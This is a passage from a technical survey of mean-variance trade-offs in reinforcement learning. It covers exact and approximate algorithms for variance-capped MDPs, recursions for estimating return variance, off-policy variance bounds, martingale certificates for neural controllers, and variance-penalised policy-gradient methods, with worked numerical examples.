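The second moment is linear, so Mannor and Tsitsiklis build their algorithms around Q = E[W²] rather than V. Let z(s, w) be the probability that a run ends in state s with a total reward of w. Then

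J = Σ w z(s, w)

Q = Σ w² z(s, w)

where the sums cover all final augmented states. Both are weighted sums of probabilities, like the mean in an ordinary constrained MDP. The possible values of the probabilities satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, so they form a polyhedron, a convex region with flat sides. The achievable pairs (J, Q) therefore form a polygon.

For the two-stage task, the corners of this polygon are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1.5, 2.5) and (1, 2). The agent can achieve any point inside it by randomising. Converting Q into V requires subtracting J², which curves the edges. The agent can have zero variance with a mean of 0 or 1, but with a mean of 0.5 its variance is at least 0.25. The set of achievable mean-variance pairs is therefore not convex.

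This can split the acceptable policies into separate groups. With a variance cap of 0.1, the mean in this task must be either between 0 and about 0.11 or between about 0.89 and 1.11. An algorithm that starts with the policy that ends the task immediately, and improves it in small steps without breaking the cap, will get stuck at a mean of about 0.11.

If the designer specifies the mean exactly, the variance limit becomes linear. When J must equal λ, the squared mean is the constant λ², so the limit V ≤ v becomes Q ≤ v + λ². A linear program can then determine whether a suitable policy exists.

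Computing time is a larger problem. If all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and a run has T steps, there are at most 2KT + 1 possible totals. A task with 100 states, 50 steps and rewards between −10 and 10 then has up to 100,100 augmented states (pairs of a state and a total so far) at each step. The running time is pseudopolynomial, meaning it grows as a power of K itself rather than of the number of digits in K. If rewards aren't whole numbers, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

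With a floor J ≥ λ instead of a fixed mean, J² can vary, so the limit on Q is no longer linear. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no exact pseudopolynomial algorithm for this case. They also left open how to find the smallest possible variance when the mean is unconstrained, though they show that some deterministic policy achieves it. Finding the largest possible variance is easier because Q − J² is concave, so any local maximum over the polygon is also the global maximum.

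Zero variance is an exception, because the agent then needs to guarantee one particular total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis treat this as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and an opponent chooses any outcome with positive probability. Working backwards through the augmented states shows which totals the agent can force. In the two-stage task, it can force a total of 0 by ending the run, or a total of 1 by playing and taking the second reward only if it is needed to reach 1.

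### Approximating the frontier

For other variance limits, Mannor and Tsitsiklis compute an approximate answer. Let v*(λ) be the smallest variance of any policy with a mean of at least λ. Their algorithm divides the possible means into narrow intervals of width δ. For each interval, a linear program finds the smallest second moment that the agent can achieve with a mean in that interval. The algorithm then subtracts the square of the interval's upper end to estimate the variance. Its estimate of v*(λ) is the lowest of these values among the intervals that contain or lie above λ.

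Because each interval is narrow, the squared mean can't vary much within it. For a chosen tolerance ε, setting δ to ε/(3KT) ensures that the answer v̂(λ) satisfies

v*(λ − ε) − ε ≤ v̂(λ) ≤ v*(λ + ε) + ε

The answer can therefore be slightly wrong about both the variance and the floor it applies to. Mannor and Tsitsiklis don't know an efficient way to approximate the variance for the exact floor the designer asked for.

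A polynomial running time can still be long. In the 50-step task above, a tolerance of 1 requires about 1.5 million intervals, each with its own linear program. If the rewards aren't whole numbers, the algorithm first rounds them down to multiples of a small unit. To guarantee the same tolerance, the proof requires a unit of about 0.00001, which allows around 100 million different totals.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis expect a different method to be faster in practice. It works backwards through the task and stores, for each augmented state, a polygon of achievable pairs (J, Q) instead of a single best value. In the second state of the two-stage task, an agent that holds 0 can finish with 0 or 1, so its pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). An agent that holds 1 can finish with 1 or 2, so its pairs are (1, 1) and (2, 4). Averaging one pair from each case gives a pair that playing can achieve. Always taking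 the second reward, for instance, gives the average of (1, 1) and (2, 4), which is (1.5, 2.5).

This method computes the full polygon for the start state before choosing between mean and variance. The polygons can have exponentially many corners, but the algorithm can replace each with a simpler shape that has roughly 1/ε corners. Because these shapes are two-dimensional, small errors at each step add up to a small total error.

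All these algorithms assume that the designer knows the transition and reward probabilities. They apply to tasks of fixed length, but the approximations extend to endless discounted tasks, because rewards far enough in the future contribute almost nothing to the total.

### Fixing the mean in every state

Variance becomes much easier to minimise if the designer fixes the expected future reward in every state, not just at the start. Piribauer and colleagues use this to find the policy with the least variance among those with the highest possible mean. They first remove every action that would lower the mean. All remaining policies then have the same expected future reward J(s) in each state s, and the smallest variance V(s) satisfies

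V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [(r(s, a) + J(s′) − J(s))² + V(s′)]

The squared term measures how far each step changes the expected total. Suppose the agent expects to earn 10 more, and an action pays 2 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 11 or a state worth 5. The expected total rises to 13 or falls to 7, so this step adds 3² = 9 to the variance. These contributions add up, as rewards do, so the agent can plan backwards again. The calculation takes polynomial time, and the resulting policy needs no memory or randomisation. But the policy never trades any of the mean for a lower variance.

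Xia extends this idea to means below the maximum in endless discounted tasks. The designer specifies a target λ(s) for every state, and the algorithm keeps only the actions that satisfy

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) λ(s′) = λ(s)

Xia proves that a deterministic policy meets all the targets if and only if it uses one of these actions in every state, so the algorithm can choose the action in each state separately. The variance follows an equation similar to the one above, but with a discount factor of γ², because multiplying a random amount by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The algorithm starts with any policy that meets the targets, calculates its variance, switches to actions that reduce it, and repeats. It finds the policy with the least variance after a finite number of rounds.

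Xia's example has two states and 12 policies, with γ = 0.5. Six of the policies have a mean of 2.5 from the first state and 4.5 from the second, but their variance from the first state ranges from 0.235 to 0.324. The algorithm finds the best of the six after changing policy once.

However, another policy has higher means, about 2.64 and 4.57, and less variance (0.196 from the first state, compared with 0.235). The algorithm can't select it because it doesn't match the targets exactly. A designer who would have been happy with a higher mean therefore gets a policy with a lower mean and more variance.

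Requiring an exact match can also leave nothing to optimise, because in a task with arbitrary rewards, two actions in the same state would usually satisfy the equation only by coincidence. If the targets are poorly chosen, no policy meets them. Xia also assumes a known model with finitely many states and actions, in which every policy eventually visits every state. Randomising among the permitted actions doesn't reduce the variance, but Xia leaves open whether randomising among all actions could.

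### Guessing the mean and correcting the guess

Xia and Yu avoid having to specify the mean in advance. Their 2025 algorithm is for tasks of fixed length and maximises the penalised score J − kV, so it doesn't enforce a limit on either quantity and can miss the best policy under a fixed cap. It replaces the true mean with a guess y, which they call the pseudo mean. The average squared distance from y is

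E[(W − y)²] = V + (J − y)²

E[(W − y)²] equals the variance of W when y is the mean of W and is larger otherwise. The best penalised score is therefore the highest value of E[W − k(W − y)²] over all policies and all values of y.

While y is fixed, this is the expectation of a function of the total reward, with no squared expectation in it, so the agent can maximise it by planning backwards on an augmented state. In Xia and Yu's version, the state records y minus the rewards so far, and the run ends with a penalty of k times the square of what remains. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current y and setting y to that policy's actual mean. Each round improves the penalised score until the policy stops changing.

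In the two-stage task, the first guess of the mean can determine the result. With k = 3, always taking the second reward scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, while taking it only after a first reward of 0 scores 1, the best possible score. Suppose the first guess is 1.5. After a first reward of 1, the agent can finish with a total of 1 or 2. Both are 0.5 away from the guess, so their penalties are equal and the agent takes the second reward. It also takes the second reward after a first reward of 0, which makes its true mean 1.5. This matches the guess, so the algorithm stops with a score of 0.75.

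Any first guess above 4/3 leads to this result. A guess between 1/3 and 4/3 leads to the best policy, and one below 1/3 leads the agent to end the run at once, for a score of 0. Xia and Yu prove that, in general, the possible values of y divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy, and the score can have a separate peak in several of them. Their algorithm is guaranteed to reach a local peak, which may not be the highest. Trying several first guesses makes a poor result less likely but doesn't rule it out.

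The algorithm finds the best policy overall if the states and actions vary continuously over convex ranges and both the next state and the reward depend linearly on the current state and action. Investing over several periods meets these conditions, and the algorithm gives the same solution that Li and Ng derived in 2000. In a four-period example, first guesses from 2 to 20 all led to a final mean of 10.1. In Xia and Yu's other experiments, the algorithm always found the best policy for controlling a queue, but found only local optima for managing an inventory.

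## How are the mean and variance of a policy's cumulative reward estimated, and how sure are the estimates?

The exact methods for bounding variance assume that the designer knows the transition and reward probabilities. A learning agent usually has only its own experience, so it must estimate J and V. For one policy and one starting state, it can run the policy many times and calculate the mean and variance of the returns. But an agent often needs these estimates for every state, for example to tell which parts of a maze are risky, and sampling each state separately soon takes too many runs. Most methods therefore use equations that link the return from one state to the return from the next.

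### A recursion for the second moment

Let W be the return from state s, and W′ the return from the next state s′. If the first reward is r, then

W = r + γW′

W² = r² + 2γrW′ + γ²W′²

Once the agent is in s′, its later rewards no longer depend on r, because the process is Markov. On average, W′ is then J(s′) and W′² is Q(s′), the second moment from s′. Taking expected values gives

J(s) = E[r + γJ(s′)]

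Q(s) = E[r² + 2γrJ(s′) + γ²Q(s′)]

Sobel derived both equations, along with similar ones for all higher moments. The first contains only J. After solving it, a program can solve the second, which is linear in Q, and then calculate V(s) = Q(s) − J(s)².

In a task with a single state, where each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and γ = 0.9, the mean satisfies J = 0.5 + 0.9J, so J = 5. The second moment satisfies Q = 0.5 + (2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 5) + 0.81Q, so Q is about 26.32 and the variance is about 26.32 − 25 = 1.32.

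### A direct recursion for the variance

Piribauer and colleagues and Xia used a recursion for variance to compare policies with the same mean in every state. It holds for any fixed policy, and it follows from the temporal-difference error, the amount by which one step changes the expected total:

δ = r + γJ(s′) − J(s)

The distance between the return and its mean is then

W − J(s) = δ + γ(W′ − J(s′))

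Squaring the right-hand side produces δ², γ²(W′ − J(s′))² and a cross term, 2γδ(W′ − J(s′)). The cross term averages zero, because W′ is J(s′) on average whatever δ was. What remains is

V(s) = E[δ² + γ²V(s′)]

This equation has the same form as the one for J, with δ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor, so any algorithm that can estimate a mean can also estimate a variance. In the one-state task, δ is r + 4.5 − 5, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. Its square is always 0.25, so V = 0.25/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.32, as before.

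Sobel's paper already contains this equation in matrix form and applies it to a small example with γ = 0.5. In one state, the agent can start collecting a reward of 1.5 at every step, for a certain return of 3, or it can wait without reward, with a 20% chance at each step of reaching a state worth 20. Waiting has a mean return of 3.33 and a variance of 13.9. An agent that maximises the mean would therefore wait, which raises its average return by 0.33 but also raises the standard deviation from 0 to 3.7.

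The factor γ² is correct only if γ is a multiplier that shrinks later rewards. Some designers instead use γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, which gives the same mean. *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves that the variance is smaller when γ is a multiplier. If the one-state task continues with probability 0.9 after each step and its rewards are not discounted, the mean is still 5 but the variance is 25 instead of 1.32. If γ reflects a real chance of breakdown, the designer should therefore model the breakdown explicitly before setting a cap on variance.

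### Learning the two quantities from experience

Temporal-difference learning estimates J without a model. After each step, the agent calculates δ from its current estimates and moves J(s) by a small fraction of δ. The agent can estimate variance indirectly, by learning Q in the same way and subtracting J², or directly, by running a second copy of the learning rule with δ² as the reward.

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, developed the indirect method for problems with too many states to list. They approximated J and Q as weighted sums of state features and proved that their algorithms converge. They chose the second moment because its equation is linear in J and Q together, which let them extend existing theory.

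Tamar and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulated pinball maze, where a controller pushes a ball around obstacles towards a target. The ball's velocity is noisy, and each step gives a reward of −1 until the ball arrives. The algorithm estimated the standard deviation of the return across the whole maze from 3,000 runs with random starting points. For comparison, they calculated the ordinary sample variance from 500 runs at each of 2,500 points, or 1,250,000 runs in total. The mean return depended almost linearly on the distance to the target, but the standard deviation did not. An area just before the first turn was riskier than the farthest point in the maze, which the mean alone would not have shown.

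A later paper by the same researchers, *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (2016), measured the saving more carefully on a financial option, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price within 20 time steps. The reference values were computed using 3.23 million simulated runs from 323 starting states. With a few thousand runs, the indirect method was much more accurate than computing a separate sample variance for each state, because it shared information between neighbouring states. Its error then levelled off, and more runs don't remove what remains, because a limited set of features can't represent the true variance exactly.

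The indirect method can also produce a negative variance, because the separate estimates of Q and J need not satisfy Q ≥ J². In a 30-state example, Tamar and colleagues approximated J with a straight line and Q with a quadratic curve, and the estimated variance was negative in the two states nearest the goal. Replacing negative values with zero discards information about those states. The 2016 paper instead fits Q subject to Q ≥ J² at chosen states, a constraint that is linear once J is fixed. This prevents negative variances in those states but can increase the overall error.

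### How errors in the mean spread

Both methods rely on an estimate of J, which is never exact during learning. Suppose the estimate in the one-state task is stuck at 5.1 instead of 5. The indirect method then gives Q = (0.5 + 0.9 × 5.1)/0.19 ≈ 26.79 and V ≈ 26.79 − 26.01 = 0.78. If the estimate is stuck at 4.9, V is about 1.83. In both cases, a 2% error in the mean causes an error of about 40% in the variance, because the method subtracts two large numbers that are almost equal.

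With the direct method, an estimate of 5.1 makes δ equal to r − 0.51. The average of δ² rises only from 0.25 to 0.2501, so V is still about 1.32. An estimate of 4.9 gives the same result. This example especially favours the direct method because it has only one state, so the errors in J(s) and J(s′) nearly cancel. Errors that differ between states affect the direct method more.

*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) bounds this effect. If ε is at least as large as both the squared error in J and a related term that measures how the error varies together with δ, the true variance satisfies the direct recursion to within 3ε in each state. These discrepancies can build up over a run to as much as 3ε/(1 − γ²) for an ordinary return, or about 16ε when γ = 0.9.

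Sherstan and colleagues compared the two methods on a four-state chain and on a small task with several actions. The methods performed similarly when the researchers learned the mean and variance at the same speed. When they learned the mean, J, ten times faster, the indirect estimate first fell far below zero because Q lagged behind J², while the direct estimate rose smoothly towards the correct value. In another test, they added random errors to J and held it fixed for 80,000 steps, repeating this 120 times. The indirect estimates were closer to the correct value on average but varied much more between repetitions. The direct estimates tended to be too high, but their overall squared error was lower.

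This favours the direct method, and when variance is capped, an estimate that is too high is also safer than one that is too low. But the experiments used small tasks and tables with a separate entry for each state, not neural networks. Sherstan and colleagues expect the difference between the methods to grow when returns are large. In some helicopter simulations, the penalty for a crash is a million points, so the second moment includes terms of around a trillion and may not be feasible to estimate.

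Their title refers to the λ-return, a learning target that mixes observed rewards with the agent's own estimates of J. Its variance equals that of the ordinary return only when λ = 1. For smaller λ, the discount factor in the direct recursion is γ²λ² instead of γ². With λ = 0.9, the variance in the one-state task is 0.73 instead of 1.32, even if the agent's estimates of J are exact. The variance of the λ-return can help to tune a learning algorithm, but a designer who compared it with a cap on V would underestimate V by almost half in this task.

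In current algorithms, a second neural network usually learns the variance or the second moment. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, object that this network adds memory, computation and settings to tune, and that its errors can mislead the agent. One of their replacements keeps several copies of the value estimates, trains each on a random half of the data and measures how much the copies differ. This is simpler, but it measures uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of returns. In the one-state task, all the copies would eventually converge to a mean of 5, while single runs would still have a variance of 1.32. Panda and colleagues' convergence proof requires only that the estimate stay within fixed limits, not that it match the true variance. The estimate can be used as a training signal, but not as evidence that a policy meets a variance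 cap.

### Learning the whole distribution

A third approach is to learn the probability of every possible return and calculate the mean and variance from that. It too goes back to Sobel, who proved his moment equations from a recursion for the full distribution. If F(s, x) is the probability that the return from s is at most x, then

F(s, x) = E[F(s′, (x − r)/γ)]

because a total of at most x requires a later return of at most (x − r)/γ.

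Bellemare, Dabney and Munos turned this idea into a deep learning algorithm, C51, in 2017. It learns a probability for each of 51 evenly spaced returns. The spacing also introduces a small error, because when a return falls between two of these values, its probability has to be split between them. In the one-state task, where returns lie between 0 and 10, the values are 0.2 apart. Splitting can add up to 0.01 to the variance at each step, which makes the final variance estimate up to 4% too high.

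The full distribution also shows how likely very bad returns are, which the variance alone does not, but it is a larger quantity to learn. Panda and colleagues think variance penalties typically need less data when the aim is a single risk-averse policy.

### How many runs are enough

With n independent runs, the standard error of the average return is √(V/n). In the one-state task, 200 runs give a standard error of 0.08 on a mean of 5, or 1.6%.

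Estimating the variance takes more data. As a fraction of V, the standard error of the sample variance is roughly

√((κ − 1)/n)

where κ, the kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by V². It is large when a few runs lie very far from the others. For returns with a Gaussian distribution, κ is 3, so a standard error of 10% requires 200 runs, and one of 5% requires 800.

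A policy's estimated variance also has to be below the cap by some margin before the data can support a claim that the policy complies. With 200 runs and Gaussian cumulative rewards, the estimate must be about 16% below the cap to show with 95% confidence that the true variance is no higher than the cap.

Estimating the variance takes far more runs when disasters are rare. If the bad outcome in Heger's example occurs in one run in 100 and all other runs return the same amount, the kurtosis is about 98, so a 10% standard error requires roughly 9,700 runs. If the bad outcome occurs in one run in 1,000, the number rises to about 100,000. With only 200 runs and a 1% chance of disaster, there is a 13% chance that no run goes wrong. The estimated variance is then zero because the sample contains none of the disasters that a variance limit is meant to guard against.

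### Using data from another policy

Running a dangerous new policy hundreds of times to measure its risk may be unacceptable. Off-policy evaluation instead uses recorded runs of a policy that is already in use. It gives each recorded run an importance weight, ρ. At every step, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that the old policy chose it, and ρ is the product of these ratios. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so ρ can be computed without knowing them.

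In the earlier one-step task, action a gives a reward of 0, and action b gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose the old policy chose each action half the time and the new policy always chooses b. Runs with action a get a weight of 0, and runs with b get a weight of 2. The weighted return is then 4 in a quarter of runs and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 1, which is correct for the new policy, but its variance is 3, while the variance of the new policy's return is 1.

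Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, show that weighting the returns corrects their mean but not their variance in general. They therefore weight the squared returns as well, since the average of ρW² is the second moment under the new policy. In the example, the second moment is 2, and subtracting the squared mean gives the correct variance, 2 − 1² = 1.

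Squaring an estimated mean still causes bias, because the square multiplies each run's weight by itself. Chandak and colleagues therefore split the runs into two halves, estimate the mean from each and multiply the results. The two estimates have independent errors, so their product is correct on average. This estimate can also be negative, and replacing negative values with zero would bias it again.

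### Turning estimates into guarantees

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a particular case. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore uses only data from earlier policies to calculate a lower bound on a new policy's expected return. The bound holds with a chosen probability.

The main obstacle is the size of the weights. If the old policy chose each action with a probability of just over 10% and a run has ten steps, a single weight can reach about 10 billion, as Chandak and colleagues point out. Standard confidence bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, widen in proportion to the range of possible values. Even with a million runs, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence would give a margin of about 12 million for a return that always lies between 0 and 1.

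Thomas and colleagues solved this for lower bounds by capping weighted returns at a chosen level, which makes their range much smaller. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. This doesn't work for upper bounds, because the true average could be higher than an upper bound on the capped average.

Enforcing a cap on variance requires an upper bound on it. Chandak and colleagues subtract the largest possible squared return from each squared return before weighting. The results are never positive, so any extreme values are very negative, and truncating them can only raise the average. Adding the subtracted amount back gives a valid upper bound on the second moment. Subtracting the smallest plausible value of the squared mean from this bound gives an upper bound on the variance.

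The bounds on the mean and the second moment have to be very tight to give a useful bound on the variance. In the one-state task, suppose the mean is bounded between 4.9 and 5.1 and the second moment between 25.8 and 26.8. Both ranges are within about 2% of the true values, but the variance could be anywhere from 0 to 2.79.

Chandak and colleagues also offer a less strict alternative, the bootstrap. It resamples the recorded runs many times, with replacement, and sets the interval from the spread of the estimates. They tested both approaches on a simulated insulin pump, a recommendation system and a grid world, with 100 trials each. The strict bounds met their stated confidence level but could be very wide. The bootstrap intervals were tighter, but the true variance can fall outside them more often than the stated 5%.

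Off-policy evaluation requires records of the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one would take. The amount of data required can also grow exponentially with the length of a run. If the old policy picked between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches a new policy that always picks the first, and all the other runs have a weight of zero. Chandak and colleagues reduce the noise by weighting each reward only for the actions that came before it, and each product of two rewards only for the actions up to the later one. Even so, the amount of data required can still grow exponentially.

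### Certifying a neural controller

If the designer knows a system's dynamics, a proof can replace sampling. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies trained neural networks that control a machine using noisy sensor readings. The network and the machine are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the sensor noise, whose distribution must be known.

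Their method searches for a function h that assigns a number to every state. To prove an upper bound on the mean reward, h must satisfy

(reward for the next step) + (expected h at the next state) ≤ h(s)

in every state where the run has not ended. The reward so far plus h then never rises on average. If h is at least K wherever a run can end, the mean cumulative reward from the starting state s₀ is at most h(s₀) − K. The condition has the same form as the one on the allowances in Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound.

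Suppose a robot is d steps from its charger and gets a reward of −1 for each step. On each step, sensor noise makes it stay where it is with probability at most 20%. We can use the function h(d) = −1.25d to prove a lower bound on its expected cumulative reward. Each step lowers the reward so far by 1 and reduces the expected distance by at least 0.8, which raises the expected value of h by at least 1. The reward so far plus h therefore never falls on average. Since h is −10 at 8 steps away and 0 at the charger, a robot that starts 8 steps away has an expected cumulative reward of at least −10.

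For a neural controller, a suitable h is too complicated to write by hand, so Zhi and colleagues train another neural network to represent it. A program then checks the condition over the whole continuous range of states, not only on the training examples. If it finds a state that violates the condition, it adds that state to the training data. Training and checking repeat until the program finds a valid h or runs out of time.

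The same functions also bound the probability of an extreme reward. For a threshold c outside the certified range of the mean, Zhi and colleagues prove that the probability of a reward beyond c is at most a + b·exp(−gc²), where a, b and g are positive constants that depend on the system and on h. This bound requires that the probability of a very long run fall exponentially with its length and that h change by no more than a fixed amount in one step. In tests on four standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, the certified bounds closely enclosed the simulated results.

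These certificates cover the mean and the tails, but not the variance. They hold for every run the model allows, so they don't depend on which events occurred in a sample, but the model of the machine and its sensors must be accurate.

### Return variance and the difficulty of safe learning

Return variance also affects how quickly an agent can find a good policy, because noisy returns make it harder to tell which policy has the higher mean. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi et al., 2026) makes this link precise for learning under safety constraints. In its setting, the expected cost of each action must stay below a threshold, and an action counts as safe only if every state it could lead to also offers a safe action.

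They measure the difficulty of learning by regret, which is the expected reward that the agent loses over K runs compared with always following the best safe policy. The central quantity in their bound is the maximum safe-policy return variance, written Var\*: the largest variance of the total reward among all safe policies. Apart from logarithmic factors, the part of the regret due to noisy rewards and transitions is at most about

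√(SAHK × Var\*)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. If Var\* is four times as large, this part of the bound doubles. If Var\* is zero, the total regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of K.

Constraints can therefore make learning easier as well as harder. Zuo and colleagues give an example in which raising the cost of some actions removes a random branch from the safe part of the task and leaves no variance from transitions. They also prove that the variance due to random transitions is at most

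(largest gap)² × (number of random branches) / 4

Here the gap is the difference in expected future reward between the best and worst states that a single action could lead to, and the number of branches is the maximum possible in a safe run. With three branches and a largest gap of 4, this variance can't exceed 12.

The agent still has to learn which actions are unsafe, which adds a separate term to the regret. This term can be large even when Var\* is zero, for example if an unsafe action's cost is only slightly above the threshold or the action rarely leads to a dangerous state. Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound of a similar form, which shows that no algorithm can avoid regret that depends on both the return variance and the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions.

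The algorithm doesn't need a safe policy to start from, so it breaks the constraints while it learns. Over K runs, total violations grow at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average violation per run shrinks towards zero. This doesn't protect the early runs, when the agent knows least about the costs.

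## How do learning algorithms trade mean against variance?

An agent that has estimated J and V for its current policy still has to find a better policy. It can't simply switch to the action with the best estimated trade-off in each state. Tamar and colleagues, in their 2013 paper on estimating variance, called the usefulness of this step questionable because earlier work had shown that it causes problems when the objective combines mean and variance. Most algorithms use a policy gradient instead. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm repeatedly changes them a little along the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction that improves its objective fastest.

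### Why one run is not enough

For the mean, a single run gives a usable estimate of the gradient. J is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability times its return. That probability is a product of the probabilities of the starting state, the transitions and the actions, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. It follows that

∇J = E[Wg], where g = Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

The sum covers every step of the run. Changing θ in the direction g makes the run's actions more likely, so the formula gives more weight to the actions that occur in high-return runs. The agent can calculate Wg without knowing the transition probabilities.

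Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, derived the matching formula for variance in tasks that end. The gradient of the second moment is E[W²g], and since V = E[W²] − J²,

∇V = E[W²g] − 2E[W] × E[Wg]

The last term is a product of two expectations. To estimate it without bias, the agent needs two independent runs of the same policy, one for each factor. This requirement is called the double-sampling problem.

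Suppose the agent uses the same run for both factors in the one-step task, where it picks the risky action b with probability p. The variance is 2p − p², so its true gradient with respect to p is 2 − 2p, which is positive whenever p is below 1. The single-run estimate is W²g − 2W × Wg, or −W²g, which averages −2 for every p. The agent would therefore treat picking b more often as a way to reduce the variance. In general, the faulty estimate averages to the negative of the second moment's gradient, so an agent that uses it to lower its variance raises its second moment instead.

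Using two runs per update would solve the problem, just as Chandak and colleagues remove the bias from a squared mean by splitting their data in half. But this doubles the experience needed for each update, so researchers have looked for ways to learn from one run at a time.

### Running averages at two speeds

Tamar and colleagues replace one of the two factors with a running average. They set a cap v on the variance and maximise

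J − c × max(0, V − v)²

where c is a positive weight. There is no penalty below the cap and a rapidly growing one above it. After each run, the algorithm makes three updates:

J̃ ← J̃ + α(W − J̃)

Ṽ ← Ṽ + α(W² − J̃² − Ṽ)

θ ← θ + β[W − 2c × max(0, Ṽ − v) × (W² − 2J̃W)]g

J̃ and Ṽ are running estimates of the mean and variance, and α and β are step sizes. (The paper's printed update omits the final W inside the brackets, but its gradient formula includes it.) β must shrink faster than α so that the policy eventually changes slowly enough for J̃ and Ṽ to keep up with it.

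Tamar and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the penalised objective, if that objective is smooth enough and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. This doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the cap. In the one-step task with a cap of 0.5 and c = 10, the objective has a peak at p ≈ 0.32, where the variance is 0.54. Raising c to 100 lowers the variance at this peak to about 0.504. However, the objective also has a peak at p = 1. With c = 10, if the agent starts with p above 0.95, a small decrease in p barely lowers the variance but does lower the mean, so the agent moves towards always picking b, which gives a variance of 1, twice the cap.

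The algorithm was tested on a simplified investment problem. At each step, the investor could move a fixed share of the money into an asset that paid more interest but locked the money in for several steps and might default. An agent trained with a variance cap of 20 gained less on average than one that maximised only the mean, but its gains varied less.

### Comparing two nearby policies

The gradient is harder to estimate in endless discounted tasks. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) shows that the gradient of the second moment then depends on the gradient of the mean from every state the agent might visit, not only the starting state. The two gradients also require different samples, because the gradient of the second moment weights later states by powers of γ², while the gradient of the mean weights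 them by powers of γ.

Their algorithms avoid these formulas by comparing two policies. They add a small random amount to every parameter at once and simulate both the original and the altered policy. A component called the critic uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the mean and second moment of cumulative reward under each policy. Dividing the differences between these estimates by the change in each parameter gives a noisy estimate of both gradients. The critic's estimate of J is the other factor in the product. This method takes two simulations regardless of the number of parameters, whereas changing one parameter at a time would take two per parameter.

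A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on variance in the objective, as it does for cost in a constrained MDP. The algorithm therefore updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove that it converges to a local saddle point that satisfies the cap on variance. At a saddle point, no small change to the policy improves the objective under the current multiplier, and the multiplier stays constant.

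Some tasks have no such point. In the one-step task with a cap of 0.5, the best policy has p ≈ 0.29, but no fixed weight on variance makes that policy optimal. At the one weight where the gradient is zero at p = 0.29, that policy is the worst choice, and any small disturbance pushes the agent towards one extreme or the other. The squared penalty used by Tamar and colleagues does have a peak close to the best policy, because its effective weight on variance rises with the size of the violation.

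Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh tested their algorithms on simulated traffic lights, aiming to make delays more predictable for drivers. The variance-constrained versions had more vehicles in the system on average than the ordinary versions, but the number varied less.

### Removing the product

Step sizes at several speeds are difficult to tune. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, remove the need for them with the identity

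x² = max over y of (2xy − y²)

The right-hand side is largest when y = x, where it equals x². Applied to the squared mean, the identity turns the penalised objective J − kV into

max over y of E[W − kW² + 2kyW − ky²]

For a fixed y, the objective is the single expectation E[W − k(W − y)²], so one run is enough for an unbiased gradient estimate. Xia and Yu later maximised the same expression by planning with a guessed mean y.

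Liu and colleagues use a slightly rearranged version, in which y tracks J + 1/(2k). After each run, the algorithm first moves y towards W + 1/(2k) and then changes θ in the direction (2yW − W²)g. If we substitute J̃ + 1/(2k) for y, this direction becomes

(1/k) × [W − k(W² − 2J̃W)]g

Apart from the factor 1/k, this update is the same as that of Tamar and colleagues with a fixed penalty on variance, but the new formulation allows a stronger proof. Because y and θ are now both updated to increase the same function, neither has to change much faster than the other, and Liu and colleagues can show how quickly the algorithm converges. With suitable constant step sizes, the expected squared size of the gradient after N runs is at most proportional to 1/√N, so halving this bound takes four times as many runs. The bound applies to a policy picked at random from those tried during training, and a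 small gradient shows only that the policy is close to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. Panda and colleagues report that in 2024 Sangadi and colleagues proved bounds that hold for a finite number of samples for an algorithm that compares perturbed policies.

In the investment problem, Liu and colleagues' algorithm achieved a mean of 29.75 with a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 28.58 and 0.86 for Tamar and colleagues' algorithm and 29.17 and 1.18 for an ordinary policy gradient. The ordinary method maximises only the mean, so if it had found its best policy, no other method could have had a higher mean. Part of the advantage of Liu and colleagues' algorithm therefore comes from better optimisation, not from a better trade-off. The results for a financial option show the trade-off more clearly, because the mean was practically the same as with the ordinary method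 (0.2478 against 0.2477) and the standard deviation was about half as large.

### Penalising the variance of single rewards

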